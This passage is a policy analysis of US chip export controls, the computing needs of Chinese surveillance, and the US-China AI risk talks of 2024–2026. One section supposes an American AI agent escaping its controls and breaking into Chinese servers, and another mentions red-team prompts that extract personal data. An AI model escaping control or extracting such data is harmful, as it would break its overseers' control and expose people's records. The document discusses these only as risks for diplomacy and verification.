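Officials had worried for years about drawing such a line. Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the department under President Obama, began drafting a similar rule in 2016. He told the Associated Press that 99% of the uses of such technology are benign, and that banning cameras that can read a face would "blow up international trade". His draft failed because colleagues thought it was too complicated. The 2024 version also stalled. The US Chamber of Commerce had objected to it, arguing that companies would lose customers who posed no security or human rights concern.

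The ban on face-recognition systems would probably have changed little in China, whose companies already led the world in that software. The restrictions on police buyers might have mattered more, because Chinese police still relied on American servers, databases and storage.

### H20 and H200 sales, 2025 and 2026

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025, although the chip fell under the old threshold, and allowed them again three months later. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD, another American chipmaker, would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

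The H200 is a much stronger chip, scoring nearly 16,000. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell it to China, with 25% going to the United States. A rule followed in January 2026. Among other conditions, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026).

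Some of the approved companies were hard to find. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that the department had cleared to build servers with H200s. Its registered office in Beijing was empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies linked to Wise Road, an investment firm on the Entity List. The newspaper had earlier found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra. An empty office does not prove wrongdoing, but a company's promise to screen its customers offers little assurance if nobody knows who is making the promise.

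On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that this happened over six months. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

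Far fewer chips have reached the Chinese mainland, in large part because of Beijing. In July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China let in the first deliveries in August, case by case. Each buyer apparently had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Times of AI.

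Washington has meanwhile tightened the rules on renting access to advanced chips. Burke and colleagues counted four failed attempts in Congress, between September 2024 and September 2025, to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through American cloud services. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 does much of what those attempts sought to do. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury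 and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Congress has considered going further. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would require licences for certain chips, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill would also write the H200 rule's main security conditions into law and strengthen congressional oversight (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). ArcaMax reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill and endorsed a complaint that it would limit the president's freedom to act. In March the committee approved a second bill, the Chip Security Act, which targets chip smuggling (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

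In early December 2026, Washington licenses H200s for Chinese buyers, Beijing lets few of them in, and Chinese companies face new limits on renting such chips abroad. The permitted buyers include some that work on surveillance. Baidu, which built a platform that analyses camera footage for a Shanghai township, has approval for tens of thousands of H200s. The licence does not mean that Baidu will use them for surveillance, but it shows that a list of specialist surveillance companies is a weak control when general technology companies also serve the police.

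### How much computing surveillance needs

A processor in a modern surveillance camera might perform 4 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its score under the chip rules would be 4 × 8 = 32, or 1/150 of the threshold. Software that picks out people and vehicles might need 10 billion operations per frame, so at five frames per second it would use about 1% of the processor's capacity.

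Describing each scene in words takes much more. Suppose that China has 700 million cameras, in line with Kang's figure of one for every two people, and that a model describes one frame from each camera every minute. The model has 8 billion parameters, and each frame takes 400 tokens, most of them for the picture. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one frame needs:

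2 × 8 billion × 400 = 6.4 trillion operations

The cameras would produce 700 million frames per minute, or about 11.7 million per second. An H200 can perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second, of which perhaps 30% would be useful in practice. The job would therefore take about 250,000 H200s, or 28% of the number of AI chips Washington has approved for China.

| Task, for one frame per camera per minute | Operations per frame | H200s needed |
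| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect people and vehicles | 10 billion | 400 |
| Make a vector for searching by description | 200 billion | 8,000 |
| Write a description with a small model (8 billion parameters) | 6.4 trillion | 250,000 |
| Write a description with a large model (using 50 billion parameters per token) | 40 trillion | 1.6 million |

These results could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and 700 million is probably too many cameras, since police have no direct access to most of those in shops and offices. The small model would need only about 7,000 H200s to cover the 20 million cameras that state media attributed to Skynet. Police could use a detector that needs little computing power to pick out the interesting frames. If it sent the large model one frame in 100, even that model could cover all 700 million cameras with about 16,000 H200s.

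The work can also be done outside a data centre. A local server that performs 100 trillion operations per second would score only 800 under the chip rules. At 30% efficiency, it could describe about 280 frames a minute with the small model. Slow memory might cut that to a third, but two such servers would still be enough for the 175 cameras in Yaodu, the Sichuan town that budgeted for software to detect abnormal behaviour.

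The controls therefore have little effect on face recognition, alarms or search by description. They could seriously limit an agency that wanted a strong language model to analyze everything, including phone calls, messages, police files and video.

### The case that controls slow automated analysis

Anthropic argues for chip controls on the grounds that Chinese laboratories have the talent, data and energy to build powerful models but lack compute. In Senate testimony, its head of national security called access to chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

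China does appear to be short of computing power. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra's testimony implied an even wider gap, with the best American-designed chips about four times as capable as Chinese ones and probably about 100 times as numerous. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but both put China far behind. Anthropic also says that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name compute as a main constraint and blame the export controls.

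The most direct evidence on whether export controls slow surveillance is the chip shortage at Geedge, the internet-monitoring company. The shortage may have held back Geedge's research on language models. But Geedge might have been short of chips because it couldn't afford them, and Chinese agencies have far more money.

Anthropic admits that the controls have gaps. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. Anthropic wants larger enforcement budgets, an end to such offshore access, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, including its repair and maintenance. The November rule partly addresses offshore access. China bought $20.7 billion worth of chipmaking equipment from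 American companies in 2024, according to Burke and colleagues.

In late 2026, after four years of chip controls, Chinese models were only a few months behind American ones. Chhabra answers this objection by asking where China would be without the controls. That is a fair question, since Chinese laboratories might otherwise have caught up, but it makes the claim that the controls work difficult to test. Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation.

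Anthropic's May paper says that most gains in AI performance have historically come from using more compute. But in December 2026 the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the same assumptions as before, about 39,000 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and the H200s in Hong Kong could handle 15 such training runs at once.

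Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, which require chips. Anthropic's paper likewise describes algorithmic improvements as a multiplier of compute. A chip shortage would then slow Chinese research even if labs there had enough chips for any single training run. But once someone has published a better method, or an open-weight model that uses it, the police can benefit without repeating the experiments.

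### Substitution, leverage and the wrong target

Nvidia argues that export bans only help its foreign competitors. Some history supports this, since Chinese companies replaced American suppliers in cameras and some police software. Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls and that China remains far behind. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge" and did not think imports would slow China's efforts to make its own.

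Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports Anthropic on this point. China restricted imports of American chips that Washington was willing to sell, and James reports that domestic chips now dominate the market. The Chinese government evidently wants self-sufficiency whether or not the United States imposes controls. The restrictions also weaken the claim that looser US licensing will quickly transform Chinese surveillance, because few of the chips are getting in.

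A related argument is that selling American technology gives Washington leverage. A police force that depends on American databases would suffer if the supplier withdrew, but that threat no longer works once the force has switched to a Chinese product. Washington has also used chip sales in bargaining with Beijing. But leverage protects people only if a government is willing to use it, and Washington made little use of its leverage over surveillance when it had the most. In 2007 the Commerce Department hosted a webinar, at $35 per person, on how to sell to China's security market.

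The stronger objection is that chip controls are aimed at the wrong target. Much of what makes Chinese surveillance oppressive needs little computing: home visits, informants, lists of banned files and rules such as the one about using too much electricity. Eric Hirschhorn, who oversaw export controls under Obama, told the Associated Press that they are an inefficient way to defend human rights, because the same computer can "type an order or type a love note". That is a good reason not to ban ordinary computers, but it applies less to companies maintaining a police database, because the buyer and the purpose are both known.

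Chip controls are even less useful for protecting Western data that Beijing already has. A million background files of 10,000 words each come to about 13 billion tokens. On the assumptions above, one H200 running the small model could process them all in eight days.

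## American-Chinese talks on AI risk

Beijing has pressed hardest on chip controls in its AI talks with Washington, while the Americans have mostly wanted to discuss accidents and misuse. Some American politicians and analysts fear that such talks will pass technology or data to China, a route called leakage through cooperation.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. The Americans raised the "misuse" of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including chip controls. The meeting produced no joint statement and no project.

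In their account, American officials did not explain what kind of misuse they meant. Geopolitechs thinks they probably meant surveillance technology, disinformation and human rights. That is a reasonable guess, and the Chinese delegation included the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator that GoLaxy listed as a client. But if surveillance came up in Geneva, neither government gave details.

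The delegations were badly matched. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in their Brookings Institution essay, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that Washington sent technical experts, led by Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who later joined Anthropic. Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. The Chinese officials wanted export controls lifted, according to Singer's (2026) *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published by the Carnegie Endowment.

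Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) quotes Melanie Hart, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, as saying that Beijing used the Biden-era meetings mainly "to gather information about the United States". This is the nearest thing to public evidence that talks have leaked anything. But Hart also complained that China often sent people without technical expertise, who would have struggled to recognise a valuable technical secret. They more likely learned about US officials' concerns and plans.

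Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant advance since Geneva and describes the other results as modest. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the statement was not a formal agreement. Both governments already thought the restraint was a good idea and negotiated only when and how to announce it. They did not have to reveal anything about their weapons, but they have no way to check each other's compliance.

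### Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander say the turning point came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and a few days later China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to government talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Trump was less keen and told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing.

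American and Chinese officials held their first session on AI in Manhattan on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans suggested each government warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. They kept chip controls out of the discussion. Sedensky (2026) quotes Bessent in *Bessent* as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency". In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese Commerce Ministry's spokesman confirms that the discussion took place but does not describe it.

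After Trump and Xi met at the White House that week, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

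The channel may not exist yet. A week after the White House announced it, Bessent told Axios he planned to propose a notification process. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said on 10 November the two sides "had agreed to establish" a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

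Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own. Such an agreement would go well beyond the nuclear understanding, but this is one official's description of a conversation. The leaders sounded further apart in public. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

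The published accounts of the 2026 talks cover runaway AI agents, hackers, biological weapons and autonomous warfare, but not surveillance or personal data. This is probably because both governments fear runaway agents, whereas Beijing watches its population on purpose and does not consider this surveillance a risk to manage.

### Fears of leakage

Senators disagreed about the talks, though not along party lines. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported them. Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, told Semafor that China might not be a trustworthy partner and that intellectual property theft was likely. He did not explain how the theft would happen, and talks about risk do not usually give either side access to the other's model weights.

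Fox News' *Talks for AI, data-sharing with China hand Beijing potentially vital tool* (2023) is about negotiations between China and the European Union on moving data across borders, although its headline suggests American-Chinese talks on AI. Emily de La Bruyère of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, says that China makes companies keep data in the country so that the government can access it. Her colleague Nate Picarsic feared that the Europeans would sacrifice security for access to the Chinese market.

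De La Bruyère makes a fair point about Chinese law, but the EU and China set up their formal mechanism in August 2024 to help European companies get non-personal data out of China. The negotiations had little to do with giving Europeans' records to Beijing, so the article is poor evidence that AI safety talks would expose Western data.

More recently, hackers used offers of collaboration to try to steal passwords. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes attempts in July 2026 by a group that the security firm considers aligned with China. According to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by ChinaTechNews, some emails appeared to come from Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and proposed joint work on AI. They then directed the recipient to a website that stole passwords. Alex Engler,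 another former White House official, received an invitation to join an AI policy project, found it slightly suspicious, and discovered the fraud by asking others in the field.

Proofpoint attributed the emails to the group based on its malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. The group had fewer than ten targets, including experts on AI regulation and export controls, which Proofpoint took as a sign of interest in American policymaking as well as technology. Such people's emails would be useful to anyone preparing for talks with Washington. But Reuters reports no connection with the official talks, and the hackers posed as Americans, so cancelling the talks would not have made the deception harder. If Proofpoint is right about the group, the case shows that Beijing's hackers can steal information without official talks.

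*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports Bessent's claim that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, a US company. This is the only data leak he has mentioned in discussing the talks, and in his account the exposed data was Chinese, not Western. Bessent thought the incident had helped persuade Beijing that its own models were powerful enough to worry about.

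### What each kind of cooperation would reveal

The risk of a leak depends on what the two sides do together. In the 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues asked whether joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals.

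| Form of cooperation | What the other side might learn | Would it involve personal data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident hotline | What went wrong, and perhaps an unfixed flaw | Rarely |
| Sharing threat reports | Who misused a model, and how | Quite possibly |
| Comparing testing methods | What each side looks for | Not normally |
| Joint evaluations | What a model can do and where it is weak | Only if the tests use real records |
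| Verification of compute | How many chips there are, where, and what they do | Only if inspectors see training data |

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. If an American company's AI agent escaped its controls and started breaking into Chinese servers, Washington would want to use a hotline to tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack, which internet addresses the agent was using, and how to block it.

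If the agent was exploiting a flaw that nobody had fixed, a full warning would reveal the flaw, and Chinese hackers could use it against American machines. Washington could tell the software's maker a few hours earlier, but the agent would keep spreading in the meantime. The warning would not need to include personal records, and no information passes through the channel until an official decides to use it.

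**Threat reports.** According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the September talks that the Americans would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Neither government has announced such an arrangement. It would be the most dangerous of the five arrangements for privacy, because a laboratory learns of an attack from its customers' accounts, including what they typed and where they connected from.

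Beijing might call a Uyghur activist a terrorist and ask an American laboratory for the activist's details. Laboratories could avoid disclosing such details by sharing only the method of attack, much as OpenAI describes banned accounts without naming their owners. That would usually be enough for another laboratory to recognise the method.

MacCarthy and Schonander want regular technical exchanges on three dangers: hacking, weapons, and errors that could cripple important infrastructure. Experts would compare how they test a model for these dangers before release and how they reduce them afterwards. The essay does not discuss privacy, but none of the three topics requires personal records.

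Singer would like the two sides to discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. But he would not let them explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. The first limit matters for privacy because models sometimes repeat personal details from their training data, and agents may have access to their users' files. An attacker could use the same prompts that extract this information in a test.

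Discussing general methods probably gives away little, because Chinese researchers have already developed their own. Singer cites Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said produced results similar to his company's.

The safest way for the two countries to evaluate AI models jointly is for each to run the same tests on its own models and exchange the scores. But scores are easy to fake, and they reveal how capable the models are, which a government may want to hide if it has a secret model. Letting the other side's experts question a model directly is more reliable but exposes more.

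The visitors could use the answers for distillation. If they asked 10,000 questions and each answer were 1,000 tokens long, they would take home 10 million tokens, less than 1% of the billions that American agencies say Chinese companies have already extracted. The content of a few answers is a bigger problem. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may produce useful instructions, so a host might let the visitors see only the score.

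Washington has not offered this kind of access. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and that the American government restricts the strongest version to approved users in the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access off the agenda for the talks.

If the two governments ever agreed to limit large training runs, each would want to check the other's chips. The simplest check is of a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, and the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. The check shows roughly where the chip is without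 revealing anything about the data on it.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, each chip regularly records a hash of the model weights it is working on. Inspectors read the records of a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for them. They need surprisingly few:

chance of catching a secret run = 1 − (1 − share of chips used)ⁿ

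Here n is the number of chips the inspectors check. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 39,000 of them, or 3.9%, to train a frontier model. Checking 100 chips would give a 98% chance of finding at least one of these. But the formula applies only to chips the inspectors know about, and smuggled chips would not be on the register.

A hash does not reveal the weights or the training data, but to confirm the developer's explanation, someone has to repeat part of the training with the real weights and data, which could include users' conversations or medical images. Inspectors could do this on a sealed machine that reports only whether the results match. Both governments would have to trust that machine, which is one reason verification is still largely a research problem. Bucknall and colleagues were writing about joint research into such methods, and that research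 would expose much less than an inspection of a working laboratory.

### Legitimacy and the price of a deal

Talks could also make Beijing look like a responsible guardian of AI while its police use the technology to repress Uyghurs. This objection has some force because the 2026 accounts don't mention surveillance, and because of some of the subjects that Chinese experts would like to add. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposes exchanges on detecting deepfakes and on content provenance, meaning records that show where a picture or video came from. Such records could help a newspaper expose a fake, but the Chinese police could also use them to find out who filmed a protest.

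The two governments also mean different things by safety. Brown notes that China's spy chief warned in September about AI fuelling "cognitive" warfare against the government, a term that could cover almost any criticism foreigners spread online. American methods for keeping a chatbot within its developer's rules would work just as well for enforcing a ban on mentioning Tiananmen.

Washington can keep such subjects out of the talks, as the Brookings list does, although general methods for controlling models would be harder to separate. Discussing runaway AI agents does not commit the United States to a view on Xinjiang. American governments negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons while criticising its treatment of dissidents. The objection would be much stronger if American officials dropped sanctions or stopped mentioning surveillance to protect the talks.

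Another fear is that Washington will give up chip controls in return for promises it can't check. According to the news site Domino Theory, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that Washington should be willing to loosen them for a safety pact because they failed to stop China building powerful AI. Singer thinks the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls out of safety talks, and they don't want Washington to use the talks to press China to give up open-weight models.

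Gordon Chang, an American commentator highly critical of Beijing, told Fox News after the 2023 summit that any AI deal would be "unenforceable", because enforcing it would mean monitoring military software. This is a serious objection to selling China chips in exchange for a promise, but it hardly applies to exchanging testing methods, since neither side would be relying on the other to keep its word.

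Washington has so far refused the trade. It kept chip controls out of the September talks and announced new limits on renting advanced chips abroad three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those limits among the strains on the relationship. Beijing may have less to gain from such a deal than it did in 2024, since it lets in few of the H200 chips that Washington already allows.

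### Whether an American lead helps

In May, Bessent told CNBC that keeping the US lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported the same view the following month. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, wants to pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls. He told Politico that a bigger lead would let the United States adopt the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. Anthropic says a close race would lead both countries to rush their safety work.

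Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA Group, thinks this strategy would undermine the talks. He argues that publicly attributing China's progress to theft and loopholes makes technical discussion harder, and that Anthropic has not explained how cooperation would continue under tighter controls. Cai thinks that when each country seeks security through superior technology, both become less secure. She also says China would not accept safety rules "defined unilaterally by the US", which are roughly what McGuire hopes to achieve.

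The history of the talks is too short to settle whether a large lead is necessary, but it gives little support to the claim that it is. The Geneva meeting in May 2024 achieved almost nothing, although Chinese models were probably further behind American ones then than they are now. The gap is now only a few months, and the two governments have agreed on a regular dialogue and a warning channel. But other conditions also changed, as China began to invest more in AI safety and both governments saw from Mythos what a model could do to their computer systems.

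Mythos is some evidence for Bessent's view, because the model that got Beijing's attention was American. But in October he gave Brown a different explanation, that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". By that explanation, Beijing became more interested in safety as its own models improved, and holding those models back might have delayed the talks.

Bessent also calls the American lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A better model can help protect Western data by finding a flaw in a hospital's software before a hacker does, but the hospital still has to install the fix. Bessent told Axios that the United States had concentrated on the "hard scramble to the frontier" and needed to worry more about resilience and defence.
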